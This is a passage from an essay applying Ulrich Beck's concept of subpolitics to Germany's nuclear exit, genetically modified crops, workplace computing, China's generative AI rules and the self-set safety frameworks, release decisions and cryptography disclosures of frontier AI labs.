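Merkel also appointed an ethics commission whose members included Beck, a cardinal, a Protestant bishop and a number of scientists (Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, *Germany's energy transition*, 2011, title page). By early May, a draft of its report recommended closing Germany's nuclear plants within ten years, mainly for safety reasons (Dempsey, *Panel Urges Germany to Close Nuclear Plants by 2021*, 2011). The commission probably did more to strengthen the case for leaving nuclear power than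 to decide the matter. An analysis from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2011) attributes Merkel's change of course to public opinion and her need for new coalition partners. The foundation is close to the Social Democrats, who were then in opposition, so it had reasons to favour this explanation, but the speed of the change makes it plausible.

The law that followed in August 2011 cancelled the extension and set a closing date for every plant. It held up better in court than the administrative order. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it but found that it violated the companies' property rights in part. The law should have provided for investments the companies made after the 2010 extension and then lost, Clean Energy Wire (2016) reported. RWE accepted that the exit itself would go ahead. Four years later, in *The Sixteenth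 Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the same court held that the Bundestag had still not fixed the fault. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion.

Operators shut the last three reactors on 15 April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. All three had started up in 1988 or 1989, according to Enerdata's *Germany shuts down its last remaining nuclear reactors (4 GW)*. That was after Beck's book appeared, and each ran for about 34 years. The Bundestag had refused to give these plants a longer life, but it had let their owners run them for roughly the period agreed in 2001, and it cannot undo the waste they left.

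Public support for the phaseout had also weakened by then. Nuclear News' *Germany completes nuclear phaseout; better news from Finland* (2023) cited recent polls in which most Germans favoured nuclear power. The magazine belongs to an American professional society for nuclear science, but leading German politicians have since come to a similar view. Environment Africa's *Germany's phase-out of nuclear energy irreversible, says Merz* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed the exit had been a strategic mistake but would not reopen the decision.

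The Bundestag could amend the Atomic Energy Act, so "irreversible" overstates the legal position. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers asked for such an amendment and a halt to demolition. They cited a report in which nuclear advocates claim that engineers could restore up to 14 reactors. In their letter, they concede that the present operators have no interest in a restart but say that only nuclear law is holding back other investors, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). The demolition continues, and in November 2026 the government reported that the operators could meet their dismantling obligations for the next three financial years, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht zum Rückbau von Atomkraftwerken vorgelegt* (2026). Legislators have made it expensive to approve nuclear power later, much as the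 investments of the companies Beck described made it expensive to refuse a technology. The legislators, however, acted after decades of public argument.

### Genetically modified crops

Genetic technology led to one of the few cases in which a court required legislative approval before a company could proceed. The chemical company Hoechst had built a plant near Frankfurt to make insulin with genetically modified bacteria, and neighbours went to court. In November 1989 the highest administrative court in the state of Hesse stopped the project, holding that nobody could operate such a plant until the legislature had expressly permitted the technology. The ruling reversed the usual presumption that companies could proceed unless a law stopped them.

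The Bundestag passed a Genetic Engineering Act within months and permitted the technology, as a legislature may well do even when it decides first. According to DRZE's *Genetic Engineering Act*, the Act is meant both to protect people and the environment from the technology and to provide a legal framework for the "promotion" of its possibilities.

Europe also regulated genetically modified crops before they reached the market. From 1990 a company needed official consent to release or sell a modified organism, and the first large shipments of modified soya from the United States arrived only in 1996. Under the consent procedure, officials treated each crop as a technical question about safety and did not consider whether Europeans wanted modified food. Greenpeace and consumer groups campaigned against the imports, and supermarkets began to remove modified ingredients from their own products.

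The approvals stopped in late 1998. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, announced that they would block new ones until the EU had rules for labelling the food and tracing it through the supply chain. People called this a de facto moratorium because no law suspended approvals. Ministers were withholding decisions that existing law required them to make. The moratorium lasted until May 2004. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that the EU had caused undue delay.

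By then the EU had passed the laws the governments had asked for. A directive of 2001 and two regulations of 2003 require a safety assessment, labels and records for each crop. Representatives of the member states then vote on the application. They have usually been too divided to reach the required majority for or against, so the decision has passed to the European Commission, which has generally approved the crop. An elected government could therefore vote against a crop for years without preventing its authorisation.

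A 2015 directive gave EU governments a firmer right to refuse genetically modified crops. They may ban cultivation on their own territory for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to show that the crop is dangerous. More than half of the member states used this right for all or part of their territory. They gave up little by doing so, because only one modified crop, a type of maize, was being grown in the EU at the time, most of it in Spain. European livestock farmers depend on imported soya for feed. Much of that soya is modified, and the EU has continued to allow it in.

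### Computers at work

Microelectronics has no comparable date, because neither the Bundestag nor any similar parliament voted on whether companies should reorganise work around computers. West German law did give employees some influence over how it happened. Under a 1972 law, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, the staff's elected representatives, before installing equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides.

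This power covers one of the changes Beck worried about, but not the choice he thought most important, which was what kind of organisation the company would become. It also applies only where employees have elected a council. The outcome is close to Beck's first future. Companies chose the technology, and unions and governments negotiated over jobs, training and privacy.

Legislatures could practically refuse reactors, fertility clinics and modified crops for several reasons. Germany had only 17 reactors in operation in early 2011, and officials can count a country's IVF clinics. Running a reactor, fertilising an egg and planting a registered seed are distinct acts, so a law can forbid them or require a licence. People could also picture these technologies, and churches, environmental groups and local residents were already organised to argue about them. Office computers, by contrast, arrived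 a few at a time in hundreds of thousands of workplaces, and no single purchase brought about the change. Unions, the obvious opponents, had mostly accepted the technology.

Organised opposition was not enough by itself, since the opponents of embryo research lost in Britain. How hard a technology was to do without seems to have mattered at least as much. Germany could burn coal and gas and build wind turbines, and European farmers could plant ordinary maize. Imported soya had no equally convenient replacement, and a company that gave up computers would have had to compete with companies that still used them.

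### What counts as a reversal

All these laws changed something, so the existence of a law is too weak a test of whether a legislature has taken back a subpolitical decision. A stricter test is whether the legislature can refuse a technology, or a particular use of it, and whether its refusal holds.

The first part requires an identifiable act that the law can forbid, or can allow only with permission that officials are free to refuse. A hearing, a safety report or a vote on subsidies does not meet this requirement. Legislators do not have to decide every case themselves. The HFEA qualifies as an instrument of refusal because Parliament created it, set limits that the HFEA cannot waive, and can change those limits.

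A refusal to allow a technology holds if the people who would gain from using it stop anyway. It has to survive lawsuits, lost investments and attempts to get around it. Germany's ban on egg donation has held within the country, but doctors have partly loosened the limit on egg numbers by interpreting it flexibly. The courts upheld the 2011 nuclear exit law but not the administrative order issued that March. The moratorium on genetically modified crops was similarly weak because ministers had no law entitling them to refuse.

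A decision can count as holding even if the legislature itself later reverses it. In June 2026 the lower house of the Swiss parliament joined the upper house in voting to lift Switzerland's ban on new reactors (*Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot nach Marathondebatte auf*, 2026). That vote is evidence of parliamentary control, just as the ban was. The standard also does not measure whether a refusal was wise. Even if Merz is right that closing Germany's reactors was a mistake, the Bundestag made that decision.

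## What do critics say the theory gets wrong?

Several of Beck's critics start from the suspicion that parliaments may never have held most of the powers he thought they were losing. Still, business does not always get its way. Germany's power companies could not stop the Bundestag from closing their reactors.

### Did any power move?

Beck writes that the potential to shape society now "migrates" from the political system into science, technology and business. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, had described much the same powers in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and treated them as a normal feature of any market economy. Company executives decide which technologies a country's industry uses, where the factories stand and how people work in them. Lindblom called these decisions public functions because they affect everyone, and he thought executives resembled unelected public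 officials.

Lindblom said that business holds a "privileged position" because a government can forbid a company to do something but cannot order it to invest. If investment falls, people lose their jobs and blame the government. Ministers therefore offer companies incentives such as tax relief, subsidies and a hearing on policy. Companies don't have to make threats, because a minister who expects a new tax to put investors off may drop it before any company complains.

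Marxist writers went further and, in Beck's summary, saw the state as a committee that manages the affairs of the ruling class. It has only enough independence to settle disputes among capitalists and impose the outcome on them. On this view, parliament could not have lost power because it never had any of its own.

Beck answers that developed capitalism has coexisted with very different kinds of government, including those of Sweden, France, Germany and Chile, which was a military dictatorship when he wrote. He also points to the post-war welfare state, which many theorists in the 1970s took as evidence that governments could act independently of business. Beck reports a Marxist reply from the sociologist Claus Offe, who argued that capitalism needs some institutions that don't follow its logic, so a government that pays unemployment benefit may be keeping the system going.

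None of this answers Lindblom, who never denied that governments can act. Beck partly agrees with him, since he says in the same chapter that industrial society had always left investment and research outside parliament's control, which would mean parliament never had this power to lose. Holzer and Sørensen, in *Politik i det refleksive moderne*, a largely sympathetic article on Beck, think it plausible that politicians never made the most important decisions in these fields.

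Beck's best defence is that he was comparing the 1980s with the decades just before. Governments had gained power over the economy as they built the welfare state, and by the 1980s they had lost confidence and room for manoeuvre. This account is plausible for Western Europe. His other claim, that technology's effects had only recently moved beyond political control, is harder to defend. Well before 1970, cars had changed where people lived and become a major cause of death, and no parliament had intended either effect.

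Beck's style makes the point hard to settle. In *Ulrich Beck*, a book-length critique, Mythen (2004) complains that Beck often describes a possible future as if it were already happening. The theory would be better without the word "migrates". Beck could still say that private decisions made without a vote have very large public effects, and that many more people objected from the 1970s.

### A word that covers too much

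Beck raises the next objection himself in the Slovenian text of his 1993 book. If everything is political, the word no longer distinguishes anything. He quotes the political scientist Klaus von Beyme, who wrote that the insight that everything is political misleads unless one adds that everything is also economics or culture.

Beck replies by separating politics that follows rules from politics that changes them. He compares this to a table where some people are playing skat, a German card game, while others are trying to introduce a different game. An engineer who certifies a reactor under the existing standard is following the rules, while one who publicly disputes the standard is trying to change them. The distinction is useful, but it only sorts political acts into two kinds and gives no way to tell which acts are not political.

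Holzer and Sørensen think the theory uses one word, "subpolitics", for two different things. Their "active" subpolitics is close to civic subpolitics, and their "passive" subpolitics is close to the techno-economic kind. The scientists who mapped the human genome, for example, count as passive because they were not trying to set a political agenda.

Holzer and Sørensen also warn against widening the concept further to include what the British sociologist Anthony Giddens called "life politics", meaning personal choices about how to live, such as what to eat and whether to marry. They argue that a decision is political only if it binds a group as well as the person who makes it. By that standard, Beck's example of couples deciding whether to have children would not count as political.

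Holzer and Sørensen also shift the question from what counts as politics to how people outside government gain influence over it. They identify two sources of influence. One is sanctions, which can be positive, such as a payment, or negative, such as a threat to withdraw something. The other is the ability to absorb uncertainty for others, an idea from the study of organisations. Someone works through incomplete evidence and passes on a conclusion, and others act on it without going through the evidence themselves. This saves them work but leaves them poorly placed to disagree.

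The European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food, shows how an expert body absorbs uncertainty. It examines a company's data on a genetically modified crop and advises whether the crop is safe. It cannot reward or punish a minister, but a minister who wants to dispute its advice on scientific grounds needs other scientists to do it. Its influence lasts only while people trust its conclusion. In the West German reactor disputes, rival experts left judges as uncertain as before.

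A carmaker relies more on sanctions. Threatening to move a factory abroad is a negative sanction, and Holzer and Sørensen observe that the law treats this very differently from bribery, which is a crime, because moving a factory is an ordinary use of property. The carmaker also absorbs uncertainty. Its engineers know best what a cleaner engine would cost, so officials setting an emissions limit may have to start from the company's figures.

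The same terms explain the Shell boycott, in which drivers used a negative sanction of their own. Danish surveys from the 1990s, which Holzer and Sørensen cite, classed about 30 per cent of consumers as political consumers, people who buy or avoid goods partly out of concern for the community. A quarter of respondents in one survey thought companies should take visible positions on important political questions. Saying this in a survey is easier than paying more at the till, so the figures probably overstate how many people would join a boycott.

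This account explains influence over government better than Beck does, but much of what interested him did not work through government at all. The doctors who offered IVF in West Germany in 1982 did not need to threaten or advise the Bundestag. They treated patients, and the procedure was already in use before politicians or anyone else outside the profession could debate or stop it. Holzer and Sørensen recognise this when they describe how a profession's earlier decisions become the starting point for legislation. They deliberately leave open whether such influence should come under democratic control, which was Beck's main concern. Their criticism is a good reason to distinguish subpolitics that influences government from subpolitics that bypasses it, but the concept is still useful.

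### The act and the argument about it

The Dutch philosopher Gerard de Vries objects to the picture of politics behind much of this debate. In *What is political in sub-politics?* (De Vries, 2007), he argues that researchers in science and technology studies who wanted the public to have more say in technical decisions treat political actors as "mini-kings", each with preferences and plans they want carried out. This picture comes from the old model of the sovereign and neglects the object of politics, which is the matter people are arguing about.

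De Vries draws an alternative from Aristotle, who held that a political community exists to help its members live well, not just to carry out their separate plans. For IVF, the mini-king picture leads one to ask whether doctors, patients or ministers got their way. De Vries's approach also requires asking what they disagreed about, which kept changing in Germany. A treatment for blocked fallopian tubes led to an argument about the status of embryos, and later to one about which embryos a doctor may reject.

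The criticism applies to Beck when he calls medicine its own parliament and government, since that makes doctors sound like small sovereigns. It does not apply to his idea of side effects, because the doctors and investors he describes cause social changes they never planned, so those changes cannot be what they willed.

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, answered de Vries in the same journal. *Turning Around Politics* (Latour, 2007) distinguishes five meanings of "political", which can be read as stages in the life of an issue. Modified soya went through something like all five. When breeders put a new gene into the plant, they created a new connection between people and things, which is political in Latour's first sense. People troubled by the crop then formed a public. Governments claimed the right to decide, and assemblies debated labelling rules. Finally, officials began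 to process applications as routine, and most people stopped noticing that the issue was political.

Under this scheme, Beck's techno-economic subpolitics falls mostly in the first stage, when people's lives are changing but no public has formed. The scheme also shows that an issue can drop out of view again after a law has passed. But it gives little guidance on who should be accountable for the first stage, and Beck's account is more helpful on that question.

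Brown (2015) offers a simpler correction in *Politicizing science*, a survey of how researchers use these words. Something can be political while nobody is engaged in politics about it, just as something can be edible while nobody is eating it. Brown keeps the noun "politics" for purposeful activity, amid power and conflict, that aims at decisions binding on a group. For example, IVF already had political implications in 1981, but the public argument in West Germany began with the birth in Erlangen. Brown's distinction also credits protesters with the work of organising a challenge. If a laboratory is always political, nobody can make it political, and the description leaves out that work.

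Beck came close to this when he placed technical and economic action between politics and non-politics. He then blurred the point by using "subpolitics" for both a clinic's work and the campaign against it. One therefore needs to know both who introduced a given technology and when people began to dispute it.

### Opponents and unequal means

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks Beck leaves political opponents out of his theory. In *On the Political* (2005), she argues that conflict between groups is a permanent part of social life, and that democracy works by turning enemies into adversaries who accept each other's right to compete. She sees Beck and Giddens as leading advocates of a "post-political" outlook, the view that the left-right divide is out of date and citizens can settle new problems through dialogue. If parties stop offering real alternatives, Mouffe argues,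 conflict returns in a worse form, with voters turning to the far right and people treating those who disagree with them as evil.

Beck did make claims of the kind she criticises. In the 1993 book, he compares the big parties to dinosaurs and proposes that future conflicts will divide people by their attitudes to insecurity, to strangers and to the possibility of shaping society. He had some evidence that old loyalties were weakening. In the 1986 book, he reports that floating voters made up about 10 per cent of the West German electorate in 1963 and between 20 and 40 per cent by the 1980s.

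But Beck did not expect harmony. He predicted that nationalist movements would succeed, and he noted that far-right parties were already winning votes by stirring up hatred of foreigners. His treatment of left and right is weaker. He admits that surveys show voters still think in these terms, but he says this is because they have no others, an explanation that no survey result could count against.

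The history of nuclear power, one of Beck's own examples, supports Mouffe on this point because ordinary party competition made a difference. Social Democrats and Greens passed the first exit law, and Christian Democrats and Liberals later extended the reactors' lives. Beck's concept can also hide the fact that some of the people affected by a decision gain while others lose, because it emphasizes the distance between those who decide and those who live with the results.

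In *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, the British sociologist Gabe Mythen (2005) criticizes Beck's remark that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". People with money can move away from polluted air. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, many poor residents could not leave because they had no transport. Beck accepted that risks accumulate among the poor, but he expected dangers to return eventually to the people who produced them, which Mythen argues seldom happens.

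Mythen accepts that many people fear the dangers Beck wrote about, and cites psychological research in which nuclear technology and chemical warfare were among the most feared. But he doubts that fear leads to action. Effective opposition takes money, education and access to technology, which are very unequally distributed, and people who feel threatened may become resigned instead. He writes that elites and experts still make the overwhelming majority of political decisions without consulting the public.

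This criticism mainly weakens Beck's hope that citizens' groups, courts and consumers could keep companies in check. A household that hardly drives can put little pressure on an oil company by boycotting its petrol, and a lawsuit takes money and time. Beck wanted legal protection for critics, but that would help people who already have the means to speak much more than the people Mythen has in mind. The criticism does little harm to the idea of techno-economic subpolitics, because a company that exposes only poor people to a danger has no more democratic authority than one that exposes everybody.

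### Armies, growth and the state's support

Beck also raises two objections himself, that subpolitics does not extend to armies or growth and that it depends on the state's law and money. He answers them with a test from the political scientist Carl Böhret. If the people with an interest in a problem can organise and bargain, Beck suggests, the state can leave much of the solution to them and act as stage manager for the talks. But some interests have nobody to bargain for them, because unborn people have no representatives and a slow catastrophe may go unnoticed until it is too late. By this test, the state should take charge of these interests, at least until somebody can compete to represent them.

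That is a sensible way to divide up tasks, but the objection was about who has power now. For military power, the objection still holds almost entirely. Beck asks whether an army belongs to the essence of the state, yet no company or protest group has taken one over. Mythen adds that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American and British governments used public fear to justify expanding their own powers. Beck had hoped that awareness of danger would give citizens more influence, but here it strengthened the executive. The 2026 dispute between a frontier AI lab and the US military over the terms of use for the lab's models raises the same question of who has power.

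Economic growth is a poor example for the objection. Voters hold governments responsible for growth, but governments depend on companies to invest, as Lindblom showed. The importance of growth is therefore one reason companies have so much freedom.

The critics are right about law and money, but a state that enforces contracts and protects investment does not necessarily choose what the contracts say or which technology is developed. Firms' dependence on the state does give legislatures and courts something to withhold, as the court in Hesse showed with Hoechst's insulin plant.

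### When a product works like a law

Beck looks for politics in the decision to develop or use a technology, while a rival tradition looks for it in the finished product. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner compared technology to legislation because both set lasting conditions under which people have to live. His best-known example, from "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly ordered to keep buses carrying poor and black passengers from reaching the beaches. Historians have since disputed the story, partly because buses were not allowed on those roads anyway.

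Winner's example of the tomato harvester holds up better. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which picked tomatoes in a single pass. It was expensive and made sense only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and Winner cites an estimate of 32,000 lost jobs. He did not think anyone had plotted this. Winner also argued that some technologies require a particular kind of authority. His example was the atomic bomb, which no society could safely keep without a strict chain of command.

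Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, applied a related idea to software in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), which popularised the phrase "code is law". He lists four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the built features of a place or system. In an online service, the architecture is code. The internet provider AOL, for instance, limited how many people could enter a chat room, so its members could not all gather to complain, though the company could message all of them.

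A person can usually break a law and argue about it in court afterwards, but software can make the forbidden act impossible. Users may never learn that someone chose the limit. Governments can regulate the companies that write the code, so Lessig did not conclude that governments were powerless.

The tomato harvester fits both accounts. Beck would call the lost farms a side effect of research, and Winner would say the machine set new terms for growing tomatoes. AOL's chat room limit fits Beck's account much less well, because AOL set it on purpose and it governed the product's main use. The term "side effect" poorly describes rules that a company builds into its product to control what customers do. An AI model's trained refusals are closer to AOL's limit than to the lost farms, because a lab puts them there deliberately.

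The two accounts also differ on what happens after the decision. Beck sees the main opportunity for democratic control before the money is invested, while Winner and Lessig draw attention to rules that stay in force for as long as people use the product. Some of these rules are easier to change than others, since a company can rewrite software in an afternoon but no one can bring back 3,400 tomato growers. In Brown's distinction, a harvester or a chat room may have political causes and consequences, but people have to start an argument before it becomes a place where politics happens.

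### Does the theory work in China?

In 1986 Beck limited his diagnosis to "all Western industrial states". Later he wrote about a world risk society, and critics asked how much of his argument applied outside the West. Mythen objects that people in poor countries face more basic and urgent dangers, such as unsafe drinking water. China poses a different difficulty because it has advanced technology companies but no contested national elections.

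In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim rules on generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. The rules took effect on 15 August. A company must pass a security assessment and file details with the regulator if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing works much like a licence, since officials can block a service from opening. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. The rules do not cover systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

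These companies have less freedom than the IVF clinics of 1982. The Chinese search company Baidu began testing its chatbot with selected users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone at the end of August, after the state approved it. The state could refuse before general release, when a refusal would still have caused relatively little disruption. But the agencies wrote the rules themselves, without a vote by China's legislature, the National People's Congress, which the Communist Party controls in any case.

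The definition of subpolitics does not work in China, where decisions made outside representative government would include the Party leadership's as well as any laboratory's. The critics are right that the concept assumes a parliament with a real claim to speak for the people, since without one nobody can measure how far decisions have moved away from it.

Parts of Beck's mechanism still apply. Chinese companies chose to build these systems, and the agencies published their first draft only in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The filing process focuses on issues such as political content, personal data and the sources of training material. It doesn't settle how offices will reorganise around the technology, so those changes can still arrive as side effects. China also shows that a state can take a decision away from a company without making anyone answerable to voters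 for it, whereas Beck usually treats state control and democratic accountability together.

Civic subpolitics can exist in China too, within narrow limits. In June 2007 thousands of people marched through Xiamen against a planned factory for paraxylene, a chemical used to make polyester. The authorities suspended the project and later moved it to Zhangzhou, a less wealthy city nearby. The plant there exploded in 2013 and again in 2015.

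## Which decisions do frontier AI labs make, and do they fit Beck's account?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the United States in November 2022 without needing government approval, whereas Baidu needed the Chinese state's approval before it could open its chatbot to the public. American labs have since set most of their deployment terms themselves and published many of them, so outsiders can see what a lab has decided and often who inside the company may change it.

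### What the labs decide

| Decision | Where the lab sets it out | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train a more capable model | Safety framework and risk reports | Senior executives |
| How much danger is acceptable | Safety framework | At Anthropic, the board, on a proposal from executives |
| Whether to release a model, and to whom | Safety framework and release announcements | Senior executives |
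| Which uses to ban | Usage policy | The company |
| How the model behaves | Anthropic's constitution, OpenAI's Model Spec | The company |

In its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to explain whether the benefits of training and deploying its models justify the risks, but it does not ask anyone outside the company for permission to train them. Beck complained that nobody had ever asked a committee "whether" to pursue human genetics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls asking himself a similar question, whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the risks depended heavily on how people built it, and then helped to found Anthropic.

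Anthropic's framework has four thresholds of danger. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make known weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists who can develop new weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, most likely inside AI companies. The fourth covers models that could automate research, especially AI research.

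Anthropic will consider the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI begins to advance at twice its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. Judging the second condition requires an estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, which outsiders could hardly check without the company's internal data.

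OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous abilities as "high" or "critical". Under the April 2025 version, an internal safety group makes recommendations and senior executives decide. Google DeepMind has a similar document.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework, make the final decision on release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. If the case for release rests largely on the argument that rival models pose much of the danger anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the release.

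A lab can also release a model widely but restrict some of its abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity. It planned a broad release but at first limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Usage policies mostly ban plainly harmful uses, such as fraud or building weapons, but they also settle matters on which reasonable people disagree. Until September 2025, Anthropic broadly barred customers from using its models to produce campaign or lobbying material. It then narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. Legislatures also regulate campaign methods, but none took part in this change.

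The rules on behaviour affect ordinary life the most. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, using a long document it calls a constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026. The document sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties, but leaves most of the rest to Claude's judgement. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on disputed political subjects such as abortion. Anthropic's choice affects every conversation in which a user raises such a subject with Claude, while the same choice by a newspaper editor would affect only one paper.

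OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, places the company's own rules above those of a business that builds on the model, and the business's rules above a user's requests. Both labs have at times asked members of the public how models should behave, but they can revise these documents without anyone else's agreement.

### How Anthropic rewrote its safety framework

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued eight more by July 2026, five of them in 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, describes the original commitment. Anthropic defined levels of model capability and the protections each would require. It would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

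Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy twice in 2025. In March it added a capability threshold for weapons development and split the threshold for AI research in two. In May it narrowed a security standard so that it had to protect a model's weights against fewer kinds of insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

The May change may have been sensible, since it is very hard to stop a determined employee with legitimate access. But Anthropic could make it without anyone else's consent, whereas a nuclear plant operator who could not meet a safety requirement would need a regulator's consent to relax it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) retained the main promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable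 levels".

Version 3.0 replaced that promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework in the announcement. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but it changed the rule because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

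That argument has some merit, because a single company cannot control the total risk. It also means that Anthropic's restraint now depends partly on its own assessment of its competitors. Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of them with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

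The 2026 versions also added duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and seek outside review when a report covers a model past the research threshold and omits important information. The company selects the reviewers, with the trust's approval. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. It was therefore changing the point at which extra precautions begin while developing models that might reach it.

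Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

Anthropic also judges its own progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal for the company to become at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as the outsiders it pays to do this. In October, Anthropic compared the results, declared the goal complete almost three months early and removed it from the current list. The comparison provided some evidence that the company had met the goal, but Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the test and announced the result.

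On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic gave up its old promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's safety framework may have contributed. The *Financial Times* had reported earlier that month that the company had activated part of it, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site. Whether or not the framework played a part, the company itself chose to pause and can choose to resume.

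### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was its most capable yet and unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic declined to put it on general sale. It instead invited about 50 vetted partners to use the model, according to the American political scientist Stanger (2026) in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*. The partners included Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had comparable tools.

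Anthropic made this decision itself. Its published thresholds do not seem to have required it, since the July 2026 framework has no threshold specifically for breaking into computers. The company could have released the model to everyone, as it had with earlier models, or kept it for its own staff.

By choosing the partners, Anthropic also chose which organizations could start fixing their systems first. A regional hospital or a foreign tax office outside the group had to wait for its suppliers to find the flaws and release fixes. Many such organizations would still benefit, because a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. A government might have drawn up a similar list, but it would probably have had to explain to a legislature why the list included a bank but not a hospital.

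Stanger accepts that the limited release may well have been the responsible course. She objects that a single company made such a consequential decision without public deliberation or any structure for holding it to account. Her objection would apply equally to a general release, which Anthropic would also have decided on alone and which would probably have done more harm. The Trump administration responded with a review process that Stanger considers just as opaque.

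### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

Cryptographic methods keep bank transfers secret and show that websites are genuine. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of these methods. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not name the affected methods. They also would not publish how or exactly when they had found the weaknesses. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

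The public had spent several days guessing by 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to newer cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, said in a joint statement with two other government offices that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three offices saw no immediate and widespread threat, an assessment they had reached "in consultation with these technology companies".

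Two days before that, Anthropic had published separate research on the mathematics behind the newer methods. Independent cryptographers did not consider this research a practical danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which the price of Bitcoin plunged and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Eventually, a US official gave an assurance that nobody needed to hoard food.

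In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) asks who gets to tell the public that its encryption is weak. NIST, the agency in charge of civilian cryptography standards, named no affected method. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew more had promised secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Everyone else had to work from hints. The head of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected. Soghoian feared a rushed replacement, which would cost more than a planned one and could disable important systems.

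There is a good case for withholding the details, since researchers who find a flaw in a product normally tell its maker first so that attackers don't learn of it before the maker fixes it. Anthropic had also been more open when less was at stake. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use.

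In December, though, no single maker could repair the flaw. People all over the world depend on the same cryptography, but the only government the companies mention telling is the American one, whose National Security Agency (NSA) benefits from weak cryptography abroad. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. He argues that people from outside the intelligence agencies should be involved in a decision to keep such a flaw secret.

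Like the nursing mother in Beck's example, the public depended on experts, but these experts worked for two companies, which decided with the government how much to tell anyone else.

### The six tests

The labs have mixed results on the six tests drawn from Beck's account. Their decisions clearly change the lives of people who were not consulted. Customers accept a lab's terms when they sign up, but patients whose hospital had no access to Mythos Preview did not, and neither did the millions of people whose banks must now replace their cryptography.

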